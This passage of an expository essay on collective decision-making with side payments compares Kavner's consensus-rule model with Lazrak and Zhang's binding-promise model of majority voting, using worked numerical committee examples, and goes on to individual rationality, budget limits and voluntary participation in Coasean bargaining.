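The algorithm starts at the default and moves through the alternatives in order of increasing total until it reaches the best one. At each step, the members who gain compensate those who lose for exactly what they lose, and no one pays more than they gain. The gains always cover the losses because the total does not fall from one step to the next.

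In the paper's example, five members must agree on alternative 1, and alternative 2 is the default.

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 | Member 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative 2 (default) | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 13 |
| Alternative 1, no payments | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 11 | 17 |
| Net transfer if 1 wins | +2 | 0 | +1 | +1 | −4 | 0 |
| Alternative 1 with payments | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 17 |

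Under alternative 1, member 1 would lose 2 units, members 3 and 4 would lose 1 unit each, and member 2 is indifferent. Member 5 would gain 8 and can pay the 4 needed to compensate those who lose. After the payments, everyone is willing to rank alternative 1 first. Member 5 ends up with 7 instead of 3, keeping the whole surplus of 4, and the other four have what they would have had under the default.

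In the committee of three, the algorithm takes a single step from y to x. Member 3 receives 15, and members 1 and 2 can divide the cost as they like as long as neither pays more than 10, so each pays between 5 and 10. The payoffs therefore lie somewhere between (5, 0, 15) and (0, 5, 15), but the model does not predict where.

Another alternative can raise the price even if it cannot win. Suppose there is also an alternative z, worth 18 to member 3 and nothing to the other two. The algorithm now goes from y to z and then to x, and at the last step it gives 18 units to member 3. If members 1 and 2 share the cost equally, the payoffs are (1, 1, 18). Member 1 cannot cut the payment, because member 3 would then rank z first, there would be no consensus, and y would win. Member 3 would get only 15 from y, so a more calculating voter would see that z cannot win and accept, say, 16 for x. Members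 1 and 2 have to pay the extra 3 in this equilibrium because Kavner assumes that outsiders rank the alternatives truthfully whatever the consequences.

### How a veto protects a promise

Under majority rule, members 1 and 2 could cancel their promises to member 3 and still choose x with their own two votes. When everyone must agree, they also need member 3's vote, so cutting the payment below 15 hurts them too. For example, if member 1 takes back one unit at (2.5, 2.5, 15), x is worth only 14 to member 3, who votes for y, and member 1 gets nothing instead of 2.5.

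Lazrak and Zhang give an example without this protection. Three members decide by majority on a reform worth −3, 2 and 2 to them, and each can withdraw promises without asking the recipient. Every vote would be needed under unanimity, but here members stop paying anyone whose vote they do not need, and the game has no Nash equilibrium and therefore no strong one.

The veto has two limits as a means of enforcement. It protects a recipient only up to the point where the default becomes more attractive, so member 3 can defend 15 units but not the sixteenth. It also works only until the vote, because member 3 has nothing left to refuse once x has won. Kavner assumes that members must then honour the promises attached to the winning alternative. If those promises could not be enforced, member 3 would be wise to vote for y unless members 1 and 2 gave the money to someone trustworthy before the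 vote.

### Do the equilibria match the core?

Every strong Nash equilibrium under the consensus rule selects a welfare-maximising alternative and gives each member at least the value of the default, so its payoffs are in the core. But many core divisions are not equilibria, so Kavner is only partly right that strong Nash equilibrium in this model "coincides with a notion of core stability". In the committee, the core is a triangle with corners at (5, 0, 15), (0, 5, 15) and (0, 0, 20), and Kavner's equilibria occupy only the side where member 3 gets exactly 15.

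An equal division of the surplus, for example, is in the core. It gives each member 5/3 more than the default, so the payoffs are (5/3, 5/3, 50/3). This is also the Shapley value, a standard division of gains that gives each member the average of what they add when the group assembles in random order. It splits the surplus of 5 equally because all three members are equally necessary for it. In Kavner's model this division does not last, because either payer can cut member 3 back to 15.

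The core does not account for this possibility because it depends only on what a coalition could get by itself, and member 1 alone can get nothing better than y. Kavner lets member 1 change a promise while member 3 keeps voting for x, which in effect lets a payer use the recipient's vote without the recipient's agreement to the new terms.

The two do match under a different rule about promises. Lazrak and Zhang allow a member to reduce a promise only if the recipient agrees, which happens only if the deviation as a whole makes the recipient better off. Under unanimity, their strong equilibria include every set of transfers that leaves each member with at least the value of the default. In the committee, this gives the entire triangle, so a promise of 18 to member 3 is as stable as a promise of 15.

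Their main model narrows the range again by selecting the equilibria with the smallest total payments, on the ground that promises are costly to arrange. Suppose a reform is worth −2, −1 and 10 to three members who must all agree. In the only outcome, the third member pays the first 2 and the second 1, and keeps 7. In our committee, members 1 and 2 would again pay 15 in total. In both papers, the group chooses the best alternative. Who gets the surplus depends on whether payers can withdraw promises and whether the group tries to keep payments small.

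### Large groups and members who hold out

Kavner's algorithm takes time proportional to the number of members times the number of alternatives, so it is fast unless the number of alternatives is enormous. That can happen in the systems Kavner has in mind, such as fleets of autonomous vehicles, where an alternative is a joint plan for what each vehicle does. With 20 vehicles and three possible actions each, there are about 3.5 billion plans. Kavner suggests looking for simpler ways to represent such problems and for methods that find approximate solutions.

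The model also seems to assume that members know one another's values. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in 1977 that no mechanism can in general choose the best alternative, balance its budget and make honest reporting best for every member. Kavner achieves the first two aims and replaces the third with the requirement that no coalition can gain by deviating. This requirement does not help if the members cannot check what member 3 tells them. If member 3 claims that y is worth 19, members 1 and 2 may well pay 19, because they would still have 1 left from x to share.

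Member 3 can also hold out openly for 19, even if everybody knows that y is worth only 15. The equilibrium rules out an unprofitable "no" vote, but member 3 may still be able to threaten one convincingly before the vote. Kavner acknowledges this with an example of two agents who get nothing if they fail to agree. One plan gives them 1 and 1,000, and another gives them 2 and 100. Agent 1 might refuse to cooperate unless agent 2 accepts the second plan. With side payments, agent 1 would do better to demand a share of the 1,001 available under the first. Kavner's algorithm would have agent 2 pay 1 for agent 1's consent, leaving them with 2 and 999. Agent 1 could ask for much more, since agent 2 would lose that 999 if they disagreed.

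Kavner warns that side payments may make the result less fair, or even less efficient, than if members acted independently, especially when some members have more power to set the price. In the model, only fairness is at risk, because every equilibrium has the highest possible total. Efficiency becomes a problem once bargaining takes time and money, or fails.

In *The Calculus of Consent*, this was Buchanan and Tullock's main objection to requiring unanimity in practice. When everyone must agree, each person's consent is worth the entire gain to the group, so each has a reason to hide their preferences and refuse concessions. Adding members makes this worse, since each is then only one of many who could block the agreement. Buchanan and Tullock still expected rational people to agree in the end, but thought the losses from haggling could exceed the gain from agreeing. In the committee, losses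 of more than 5 units would leave the members worse off as a group than if they had stayed with y.

A lower quota weakens the incentive to hold out, because the others can replace a stubborn member. Buchanan and Tullock mention towns where a fifth of the property owners in an area can object to an exception from the zoning rules. A developer there needs the consent of most owners but can do without the few who demand the largest payments. But replaceable members also lose the veto that protected the promises made to them.

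## Can binding promises stabilise a majority decision?

Under majority rule, something other than a veto has to protect the promises. Lazrak and Zhang study promises that a member can withdraw only with the recipient's consent. In their model, a committee of I members votes on a reform, which needs κ votes to replace the status quo. They set the value of the status quo at zero for everyone, so uᵢ is member i's gain from the reform, or loss if it is negative. The uᵢ sum to more than zero, so the reform maximises welfare.

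Before the vote, members promise one another payments that depend on whether the reform passes. Nobody can promise a negative amount, and everyone must honour their promises for the outcome that occurs. Members then vote for the outcome that is worth more to them, payments included, and for the reform if the two are equal.

### How promises unravel

The members of the earlier committee gain −3, 2 and 2 from a reform that needs two votes. In this example, they can retract promises freely, and members 2 and 3 start by promising to compensate member 1 in full. At each step below, one member changes a promise without asking anyone and gains by it.

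| What changes | Reform | Payoffs of members 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point: members 2 and 3 each promise member 1 1.5 if the reform passes | passes | (0, 0.5, 0.5) |
| Member 2 cancels | passes | (−1.5, 2, 0.5) |
| Member 3 cancels | passes | (−3, 2, 2) |
| Member 1 promises member 2 2.5 if the reform fails | fails | (−2.5, 2.5, 0) |
| Member 3 promises member 2 1 if the reform passes | passes | (−3, 3, 1) |
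| Member 3 cuts this promise to 0.6 | passes | (−3, 2.6, 1.4) |
| Member 1 raises the offer to member 2 to 2.7 | fails | (−2.7, 2.7, 0) |

All three members initially vote for the reform, so members 2 and 3 can each stop paying member 1 without endangering it. But once member 1 gets nothing, defeating the reform is worth 3 to member 1, who can buy member 2's vote for a little over 2. Member 3 then has to pay member 2 but offers as little as possible, so member 1 can outbid the offer.

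Lazrak and Zhang prove that this holds for every set of promises. A member's net gain is what they gain from the reform after counting the promises for both outcomes. Transfers cancel out, so the three net gains always add up to 1. If the reform is failing, the member with the largest net gain can pay the other two enough to raise their net gains to ⅓ each, and still keep ⅓.

If somebody pays for the reform and it is passing with all three members in favour, no single vote matters, so the payer can cancel the payment. If only two favour it, the payer can stop paying the opponent or pay a supporter slightly less. If one of those two supporters is indifferent, the opponent can win them over with a tiny offer. If the reform is passing and nobody pays for it, member 1 can have it defeated for 2.5 and save half a unit.

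More generally, they report that with free retraction the only Nash equilibria are those in which nobody actually pays, because all the promises are for the losing outcome. (Unanimity is an exception. An opponent with a veto who receives exactly their loss votes for the reform, and no payer can pay less without losing that vote.)

### The recipient's consent

Under the consent rule, a coalition can change promises only if it includes everyone who changes one and everyone whose incoming promises it cuts, and all of them gain. Members who receive larger promises do not have to agree, because they can always promise the money back. The same promises would be stable if retraction were banned completely, since a recipient willing to give up 3 units can promise the payer 3 units instead.

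Like a complete ban, the consent rule prevents every deviation that leaves the decision unchanged. But it does not protect a recipient if the decision changes. A promise to pay if the reform passes lapses when the reform fails, and nobody needs the recipient's permission to vote against the reform. Any remaining threat to the reform must therefore come from a coalition that can defeat it.

### When promises are stable

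Defeating the reform takes I − κ + 1 votes. Lazrak and Zhang's main result is that promises are stable if and only if, for every coalition C of at least that size,

Σ (uᵢ + rᵢ − sᵢ) ≥ 0 (over the members i of C).

Here rᵢ is member i's net transfer if the reform passes and sᵢ is the net transfer if it fails, so the expression in brackets is i's net gain. After transfers, every group that could defeat the reform must gain from it in total.

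The condition is necessary because, if some such group would lose in total, its members could vote the reform down and divide what they save so that each of them is better off. It is also sufficient. Suppose the condition holds but a coalition defeats the reform by making new promises. The coalition's members and everyone else who now votes against the reform must all get more from its defeat than they had from the reform. The condition implies that the extra money could only come from members outside this group, but they have made no new promises, so the coalition cannot defeat the reform.

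Checking the I − κ + 1 members with the smallest net gains is enough. This test resembles the one that followed from Kaneko's theorem, but it applies after transfers instead of before them, so members can pay each other to make an unsafe decision pass the test.

Promises that satisfy the condition always exist. The supporters can compensate every opponent in full and share the cost in proportion to their gains. Since the total gains exceed the total losses, each supporter still gains. If the members' gains are −3, 2 and 2, members 2 and 3 each pay 1.5 to member 1, as in the first row of the table. Nobody then has a negative net gain, so no coalition does either, whatever the quota. The unravelling cannot begin, because member 1 will not consent to the first cancellation.

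A higher quota lets smaller groups defeat the reform, so promises must meet more conditions to be stable. Promises that are stable under one quota are therefore stable under any lower one.

The reform also passes in every strong equilibrium. Whatever the members have promised, their net gains add up to a positive total. If the reform were failing, they could add promises that give each member an equal share of this total, and all of them would be better off voting for it.

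### The committee of three with binding promises

In the running example, y is the status quo and x is the reform. Members 1 and 2 gain 10 each from x, and member 3 loses 15. The core was empty because each pair could demand too much. Members 1 and 2 could together demand 20, since they form a majority and could choose x without paying anyone.

Once they have promised member 3 money and cannot withdraw it, they no longer have this option. They can keep x and pay, or choose y and get nothing. If all the promises are for x, the conditions on the pairs become

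a₁ + a₂ ≥ 0,  a₁ + a₃ ≥ 15,  a₂ + a₃ ≥ 15.

Adding them gives a required total of 15 instead of 25, and x provides 20. The last two conditions leave members 1 and 2 with at most 5 each. The cheapest solution is for each to promise member 3 five units if x wins, which gives payoffs of (5, 5, 10).

Member 3 still votes for y, which would give them 15 instead of 10, but loses the vote. The payments make it unprofitable for member 3 to buy a second vote. Members 1 and 2 would each want more than 5 to switch to y, and paying either of them would leave member 3 with less than 10.

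Members 1 and 2 both have to pay. If member 1 alone promised 10, the payoffs would be (0, 10, 10) and member 1 would have no reason to support x. Member 3 could then pay member 1 just 2 units to support y and keep 13.

Member 3 must be paid 15 to accept x when the decision requires unanimity, but only 10 under majority rule, because member 3 then needs another member's vote to keep y. The payment of 10 makes x stable even though member 3 ends up 5 units worse off than under y.

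Lazrak and Zhang contrast their result with the "chaos theorems", which show that majority votes over alternatives with several dimensions usually have no stable outcome. A vote on a reform with promises attached resembles such votes because every possible set of payments is in effect another alternative. Lazrak and Zhang attribute the difference in results mainly to the consent rule and to payments that depend on the outcome.

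Kavner, who lets payers retract promises without consent, proves that equilibria always exist under the consensus rule but leaves the question open for other voting rules. For those rules, Kavner gives a test for deviations that change the outcome. If everyone likes the chosen alternative at least as much as any rival, a coalition can switch to a rival only by redirecting money that its members have promised for that rival. In the committee of three, members 1 and 2 could meet this condition by paying 7.5 each, which gives payoffs of (2.5, 2.5, 15). With no promises for y, no pair could then gain by switching to it. The only remaining risk under majority rule would be that members 1 and 2 cut their payments, which requiring consent for retractions would prevent.

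### The smallest sufficient payments

Many sets of promises are stable, including some in which a member pays more than the reform is worth to them. Lazrak and Zhang therefore concentrate on the stable promises with the smallest total. They expect members to coordinate to avoid excessive promises, since a payer cannot undo one alone. They add that large promises have drawbacks outside the model. For example, too many amendments can take a bill away from its original purpose. When British MPs traded votes during the railway boom of the 1840s, keeping the favours small lowered the risk of detection.

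In every cheapest solution that involves payments, one supporter of the reform is the critical voter. Only members who gain at least as much as this voter ever pay, and only those who gain less ever receive payments. Nobody pays more than they gain, and no recipient has a larger net gain than any payer. If one did, the payers could slightly reduce that recipient's payment and the promises would still be stable.

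The following table gives one cheapest solution for each of five committees, with all payments depending on the reform's passing.

| Gains from the reform | Votes needed | Net transfers | Net gains afterwards | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, −1, 10) | 2 of 3 | (2, 1, −3) | (0, 0, 7) | 3 |
| (−4, 1, 5) | 2 of 3 | (3, 0, −3) | (−1, 1, 2) | 3 |
| (−5, 1, 2, 10) | 3 of 4 | (3, 1, 0, −4) | (−2, 2, 2, 6) | 4 |
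| (−5, 1, 2, 3) | 3 of 4 | (4.5, −0.5, −1.5, −2.5) | (−0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 4.5 |
| (10, 10, −15), the running example | 2 of 3 | (−5, −5, 10) | (5, 5, −5) | 10 |

In the first committee the reform fails without payments. Member 3 needs only one more vote and could buy member 2's for 1 unit. But members 1 and 2 would still lose 2 between them, so member 1 would pay member 2 to vote against the reform. To prevent this, member 3 has to cover their combined loss of 3, just as under unanimity. Majority rule only gives member 3 more freedom in dividing the 3 units, which could all go to member 1 or all to member 2. If the supporters are two or more votes short, they lose this freedom and have to pay each opponent exactly what that opponent loses.

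The payments in such cases grow with the opponents' losses. Lazrak and Zhang suggest that this fits the return of earmarks to an increasingly polarised US Congress. They do not test the idea, and the timing alone is weak evidence for it.

### Payments to lukewarm supporters

If members 1, 2 and 3 have gains of −4, 1 and 5, the reform passes by two votes to one without any payments. However, member 1 would pay up to 4 to defeat it, and member 2 would sell their vote for little more than 1. Members 1 and 2 lose a combined 3 from the reform, and member 3 has to make up this amount to prevent such a deal.

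Member 3 can do so by paying the opponent (member 1), the lukewarm supporter (member 2) or both. If member 3 pays all 3 units to member 1, member 1's loss falls to 1, which is no more than the price of member 2's vote. If member 1 gets 2 units and member 2 gets 1, the loss and the price are both 2. But the decision is not stable if member 2 gets more than 1 of the 3 units. If members 1 and 2 each got 1.5, for example, the net gains would be (−2.5, 2.5, 2), and member 1 could profitably buy member 3's vote instead.

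In the committee with gains of −5, 1, 2 and 10, any two members can defeat the reform. The pair most likely to do so is members 1 and 2, who together lose 4. Member 4 can cover this loss alone by paying 3 units to member 1 and 1 to member 2. Lazrak and Zhang compare lukewarm supporters like member 2 to Joe Manchin, a moderate Democrat whose support was often decisive in a closely divided US Senate.

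Who pays also matters. Suppose member 3 pays 1 unit and member 4 pays 3, and members 1 and 2 receive 2 each. The total is still 4, but the net gains are now (−3, 3, 1, 7). Member 3 is now the cheapest supporter to win over, and member 1 can afford it.

### When the payers become targets

If member 4 gains only 3 instead of 10, this problem is unavoidable. Members 1 and 2 still lose 4 between them, but members 3 and 4 cannot pay 4 without their gains falling below member 2's. After they pay 3 units to member 1, the net gains are (−2, 1, 1, 1). Member 1 would then pay up to 2 to defeat the reform, and any of the other three would accept slightly more than 1.

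Further payments reduce member 1's loss, but they also make the payers cheaper to win over. If members 2, 3 and 4 each pay another amount z, the reform becomes safe when

(−2 + 3z) + (1 − z) = 0,

which gives z = ½. The total is then 4.5. Member 2, who could have received money in the previous committee, now has to pay. The committee as a whole gains less from the reform than before, but it needs larger payments to protect it.

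In such cases Lazrak and Zhang find that every payer ends up with the same net gain:

u* = (u₁ + … + u_I) / (κ − 1).

Under the cheapest stable promises, the I − κ + 1 smallest net gains sum to zero, so the other κ − 1 members hold the committee's entire gain. They must share it equally, because a payer with less than the others would be the next target. In the committee just described, the entire gain is 1 and κ − 1 is 2, so each payer keeps ½. In the running example, the entire gain is 5 and κ − 1 is 1, so members 1 and 2 keep 5 each.

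### How a committee might get there

In Lazrak and Zhang's model, committee members make their promises simultaneously, and the model does not explain how they find a stable set of promises. In a separate exercise, coalitions respond to each other in turn and consider only their immediate gain. Suppose the reform gives members 1 to 4 gains of −5, 1, 2 and 10. Member 1 first promises member 2 slightly more than 1 if the reform fails. Members 2 and 4 then form a coalition. Member 2 promises the money back, while member 4 promises 3 units to member 1 and 1 to member 2 if the reform passes. These two steps bring the committee to the stable net gains of (−2, 2, 2, 6).

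Two steps are always enough to reach stable promises if the reform lacks votes at first, or if its supporters can pay without becoming targets, provided the right coalitions form. Other coalitions may lead the committee to different stable promises, or into an endless cycle of ever smaller payments.

This result does not cover the running example, where the payers do become targets. Two steps can be enough there too, but the money goes to someone else. Suppose member 3 promises member 2 eleven units if y wins, and member 1 replies by promising member 2 five units if x wins. Member 2 would then get 15 from x and 11 from y, so x wins with payoffs of (5, 15, 0).

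Member 3 cannot prevent this, because after paying 11, member 3 would have only 4 left from y, and winning over member 2 would cost more than 4 extra. Member 3 would like to cancel the offer to member 2 and pay member 1 six units to vote for y, but member 2 will not consent. The committee chooses x, just as it does when members 1 and 2 each promise 5 to member 3, but here member 2 gets the 10 units that member 3 would have received.

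Member 1 also has to anticipate counteroffers. An offer of 2 units would have been enough to bring member 2 back to x, but member 3 could then have raised the bid.

### Who enforces consent?

Consent is a strong assumption because it rules out the move that undid majority decisions before. The theorem therefore applies only to committees that can prevent that move.

Sometimes the law makes promises binding. Contracts normally bind the parties until they agree to change them, and Bernholz's solution for the factories and the laundry used the same rule. Creditors who vote on a bankruptcy plan may never deal with one another again, but a court can enforce the plan's terms. Lazrak and Zhang also mention online organisations that make decisions through smart contracts, which are agreements written as computer code that executes automatically. Such a contract could require the recipient's approval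 before anyone cancels a promise.

Promises are harder to make binding in legislatures, because courts will not usually enforce a promise of political support and a majority can often remove a concession from a bill before the final vote. Here Lazrak and Zhang rely on norms of cooperation, which they assume rather than derive. They suggest that such norms could develop in a committee that votes on many issues. If members' interests change from issue to issue, everyone expects to be in the minority at some point, and everyone benefits if the majority keeps its promises.

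They cite *Repeated Majority Voting* (Macé and Treibich, 2024), which finds that repetition can make majority voting considerably more efficient. Members sometimes vote against their immediate preference for the group's long-term interest. They cooperate through votes rather than payments, so the finding supports the suggestion only indirectly.

In *Cooperation and punishment under repeated majority voting*, Epple and Riordan (1987) try to explain why politics is more stable than voting theory predicts. They show that people in long-term political relationships can maintain very stable allocations if they have strong norms for punishing anyone who defects. But punishment can sustain many different allocations, so repeated voting allows a committee to keep its promises but doesn't guarantee that it will.

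The argument is also weaker where the same people win every time, because members of a permanent majority would lose little if nobody kept promises to the minority.

### Payments for individual votes

These results apply only to payments that depend on the outcome. Lazrak and Zhang think this is important because such a payment, unlike a payment for a vote, gives the recipient a stake in the decision itself and so ties the interests of payer and recipient together.

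Suppose member 3 offers members 1 and 2 one unit each if y wins. Both will ignore the offer, because x is worth 10 to each of them. Now suppose member 3 offers one unit for each vote for y, whatever the result. If member 1 expects member 2 to vote for x, member 1's vote is decisive and the offer is too low. But if member 1 expects member 2 to accept, y will win anyway and member 1 may as well take the money. The payoffs could then be (1, 1, 13). Members 1 and 2 would both be better off if they both voted for x, but neither gains by switching alone.

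When payments depend on the recipient's own vote, comparing what the two outcomes are worth to a member is no longer enough to predict how that member will vote. In a preliminary analysis, Lazrak and Zhang found it uncertain whether stable promises still exist in this case. Corporate vote trading often takes this form, with the money paid up front, so their result does not show that such trading leads shareholders to the best decision.

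## How does individual rationality limit what a coalition can do?

In every model so far, members join a coalition only if they expect not to lose by it. This requirement, called individual rationality, means little without a baseline, the payoff that members compare with the deal. The table gives four possible baselines for the committee of three under majority rule, with y as the status quo.

| Baseline | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Total |
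|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each member can secure alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The status quo, y | 0 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| The outcome without payments, x | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| The present agreement, for example x with members 1 and 2 each paying member 3 five | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |

The agreement in the last row is the cheapest one that makes x stable when payers need consent to retract. It gives all three members more than they could secure alone. But member 3 has 5 less than under the status quo, and members 1 and 2 each have 5 less than if nobody had paid. No division of the 20 units could avoid all three shortfalls, since that would take 10 + 10 + 15 = 35.

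Members 1 and 2 may still be right to pay. In a committee without payments, each would get 10 units. They can no longer count on that once member 3 can buy votes, because member 3 could make a deal for y with one of them and leave the other with nothing.

The choice of baseline matters less under unanimity. If y is the default, any member can keep it by refusing x, and y also remains the outcome if nobody pays. The baseline payoffs are then (0, 0, 15) whether the baseline is what members can secure alone, the status quo or the outcome without payments.

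A baseline can also serve as a standard of fairness. Curello and Jindani (2026), in *Social choice with transfers*, start from "stand-alone claims", the most that a person or coalition could get if the group ignored everyone else. In their example, a power plant at location A is worth 8 to city 1 and 2 to city 2, while location B is worth 2 and 4. City 1 can claim 8, city 2 can claim 4, and together they can claim 10. City 1 adds 8 to the total claim if it joins first and 6 if it joins second, so it gets the average, 7, and city 2 gets the remaining 3. The plant goes to location A, and city 1 pays city 2 one unit. In the committee of three, the members' own claims are 10, 10 and 15, and the same method gives each of them 20/3. But nobody can enforce these claims, so members 1 and 2 could still outvote member 3 and keep 10 each.

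### Paying to stop a wasteful project

In Buchanan and Tullock's road example, two members of a group of three tax the whole group to repair their own roads, which changes the holdings from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (5/12, 5/12, 0). *Majority Rule, Game Theory, and Pareto Optimality* then considers what happens if the third member can pay the other two to drop the project.

The third person keeps 1/3 without the project, and so would pay up to 1/3 to stop it. The other two would each give up a gain of 5/12 − 1/3 = 1/12, so together they want at least 1/6. Any payment from 1/6 to 1/3 leaves all three at least as well off as the project would. The result can range from (5/12, 5/12, 1/6) to (1/2, 1/2, 0), depending on how well each side bargains.

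The payment prevents the waste, and it is rational for the third person when the alternative is losing everything. But it leaves that person with at most half of what they had before the others proposed the project.

Buchanan and Tullock write the condition for individual rationality as v({i}) ≤ xᵢ, where xᵢ is person i's final payoff and v({i}) is what i held at the start. If the money for the roads comes from an outside grant, everyone starts with nothing and the condition always holds. If it comes from taxes, the condition fails for whoever is outside the majority. In the theory of the core, however, v({i}) is what person i can secure alone. Here that is zero, because any two people can tax away everything the third has, so by that definition even (1/2, 1/2, 0) is individually rational.

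The threat works only if the majority would carry it out. Its two members start with 2/3 between them, so they gain only from projects that give them more than that. If repairs were worth 60% of their cost, the two would end up with 0.3 each, and the third person could safely refuse to pay.

Person 3 can also try to split the majority. If persons 2 and 3 use the project money instead, person 2 could take 7/12 and person 3 could take 3/12, which is more than the 1/6 person 3 would have left after the smallest payment that would stop the project. But person 1 can then offer person 3 an equal split of 5/12 each, which starts the familiar cycle.

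People might also judge a voting rule before they know who will be in the majority. If each person has an equal chance of being left out, a rule that leads to (1/2, 1/2, 0) gives everyone 1/3 on average, which is what they already have. The wasteful project gives them only 5/18 on average. A risk-neutral person could therefore accept a rule that lets the majority take money from the minority, but not one that leads to the wasteful project.

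### Who has to agree to a deviation?

Kavner applies individual rationality only to the members who take part in a deviation, and uses the present agreement as their baseline. Member 3 can therefore buy a vote for y by compensating only member 2. If member 1 also had to agree, member 3 would need another 10 and could not afford the move. So individual rationality limits a coalition more when a deviation needs more participants.

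A coalition cannot make outsiders pay for its plans. In Kavner's model, anyone who starts paying for an alternative, or pays more for it than before, must have joined the deviation. A recipient who only gets less may be an outsider, because the payer can cut the payment alone. (Kavner first cancels out chains of payments. If member 1 owes member 2 three units and member 2 owes member 3 the same amount, member 1 counts as paying member 3 directly.)

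This leaves two ways to fund a move to another alternative. Some participants may value the new alternative more than what they have now, and they can pay from that gain. Others may have promised money to someone if the new alternative wins, and they can cancel those promises or redirect the money.

When the chosen alternative has full coverage, nobody has a spare gain, and only the promises are left.

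### The reallocatable-amount test

Kavner turns this into a test. Let b be the chosen alternative, â a rival, and j a member who is supposed to gain from a switch to â. Other members can help j by redirecting money that they have promised for â. This doesn't change what they themselves would get from â, so they will agree only if they are already indifferent between â and b. If S is the set of these indifferent payers, the reallocatable amount is

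RA(j, S, â) = Σ max{0, −tᵢ(â)} (over the members i of S) + max{0, −tⱼ(â)}.

Net transfers are negative for payers, so the sum is the money that the indifferent payers can redirect. The last term is what j can save by cancelling j's own promises. Kavner proves that, under at least one voting rule, a coalition can profitably switch to â if and only if some member j satisfies

RA(j, S, â) > Uⱼ(b) − Uⱼ(â).

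For example, suppose that member 1 pays member 3 eight units for x, member 2 pays member 3 seven units for x, and there is a third alternative, z.

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x with payments | 2 | 3 | 15 | 20 |
| y, no payments | 0 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| z before payments | 6 | 1 | 10 | 17 |
| z, member 1 promises member 3 four | 2 | 1 | 14 | 17 |
| z, member 1 promises the four to member 2 instead | 2 | 5 | 10 | 17 |

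With the promise to member 3 in place, x has full coverage. Member 1 is indifferent between x and z and can redirect 4 units. Member 2 needs only 3 − 1 = 2 to be as well off under z as under x, so the test finds a possible deviation. After the change, member 2 gains 2, member 1 loses nothing, and member 3, who is outside the coalition, gets 10 instead of 15.

Member 1 could also cancel the promise and get 6 from z. Any indifferent payer can do the same, so given full coverage, a switch to â is possible under some rule exactly when â was originally worth more to some member than what that member now gets from b. To be safe from both y and z under every rule, x would have to give the members at least 6, 1 and 15, a total of 22, but it provides only 20.

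The words "under some rule" are a serious qualification. Kavner's result covers any rule that treats voters alike, never penalises an alternative for gaining support and always selects a single winner. The proof uses an extreme case in which the alternatives have a fixed order. Unless the voters are unanimous, the winner is the earliest alternative in that order that any voter ranks top. If z comes before x, member 2 can make z win with one vote. Under the consensus rule the same deviation fails, because member 3 would rank x above z.

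A rival that fails the test is therefore harmless under any rule, but one that passes may also be harmless under the rule the group uses. Kavner notes that under some common voting rules, even deciding whether a given coalition can change the winner is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every large case. The test is quick, so it can shorten the list of rivals that need this harder check.

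It also covers only deviations that change the outcome, so it would not detect that members 1 and 2 can cancel their payments under majority rule.

### Paying more than the decision is worth

Stable promises can leave a payer with a loss. Lazrak and Zhang give an example with the committee whose members gain −4, 1 and 5 from a reform and decide by majority. Suppose member 3 promises 6 units to member 1 and 1 unit to member 2 if the reform passes. The net transfers are (6, 1, −7) and the payoffs are (2, 2, −2), so member 3 pays 7 for a reform worth 5.

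Member 3 would save 2 if the reform failed, but needs a second vote to defeat it. Members 1 and 2 now gain 2 each from the reform, so either would want more than 2 to vote against it. Member 3 cannot retract the promises without the recipients' consent, which they have no reason to give. The promises meet the condition for stability because every pair's net gains add up to at least zero.

The condition shows that nobody can profitably undo these promises, but not why member 3 would make them. The cheapest stable promises cost member 3 three units and still leave it two units better off than under the status quo.

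Kavner's requirement that members can reach an agreement from the outcome without payments would be too strict here. Without payments, the reform passes and member 3 gets the full 5, so even the three-unit promise looks like a loss. But member 3 has good reason to pay, because otherwise member 1 could buy member 2's vote. The outcome without payments is a sensible baseline when people pay to improve on it, as in Kavner's consensus model, but not when they pay to stop others from overturning it.

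### When members lack the money

A small budget can limit a member whose benefits don't come as money. If member 3's 15 units from y arrive as money, member 3 can pay for a vote with that money, but if they consist of a quieter street or a better view, member 3 has to pay from savings.

Suppose member 3 has savings of only 10. Under majority rule, member 3 cannot offer members 1 or 2 more than x gives them, so x is safe without any payments. This budget limit provides the stability that the core lacked. Under unanimity, with y as the default, budget limits can do harm. If members 1 and 2 have 7 units each, they cannot raise the 15 that member 3 needs to accept x, so the committee keeps y although x is worth 5 more in total.

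In both cases, the lack of money preserves the outcome that would occur without payments, whether or not it is the best. Unequal budgets are a bigger problem. If members 1 and 2 have no savings and member 3 has 11, the supporters of x cannot make the promises of 5 each that would protect it, but member 3 can buy a vote for y.

### Staying out of the agreement

People can also refuse to negotiate and leave others to pay. In *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* (1997; journal version 2000), Dixit and Olson argue that a truly voluntary agreement has two stages. People first decide separately whether to join, and then only those who joined bargain. In a simple model of a public good, they find outcomes ranging from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but even very small transaction costs eliminate the efficient equilibrium.

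People can benefit from a public good without paying for it, so they are tempted to stay out. Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011), in *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, show that this temptation can arise even when the owners can exclude non-payers. Suppose two families on an island want an electricity cable. A high-quality cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, while a low-quality one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. Together they would buy the high-quality cable and gain 8 each.

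Suppose family A refuses to contribute and plans to negotiate access later. Family B expects to sell access for half of what it is worth to A. B would gain 24 − 32 + 12 = 4 from the better cable and 20 − 25 + 10 = 5 from the worse one, so it buys the worse one. Family A gets 10, which is more than the 8 it would get by joining.

Both families are better off than without electricity, but they gain 15 in total instead of the 16 that the better cable would yield. Each family compares joining the agreement with the 10 it can get from a cable the other family buys, rather than with having no cable. Keeping both in the agreement would therefore take a total gain of 20, which is more than the better cable yields.

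This argument depends on how the negotiations work. Ellingsen and Paltseva assume that people can ignore all offers for as long as they wish, but cannot make their own offers while doing so. They regard the second assumption as debatable. In *Confining the Coase Theorem*, they later model contract negotiations and find that two parties reach an efficient outcome even when participation is voluntary. With more than two parties, there are situations in which every equilibrium they consider is inefficient.

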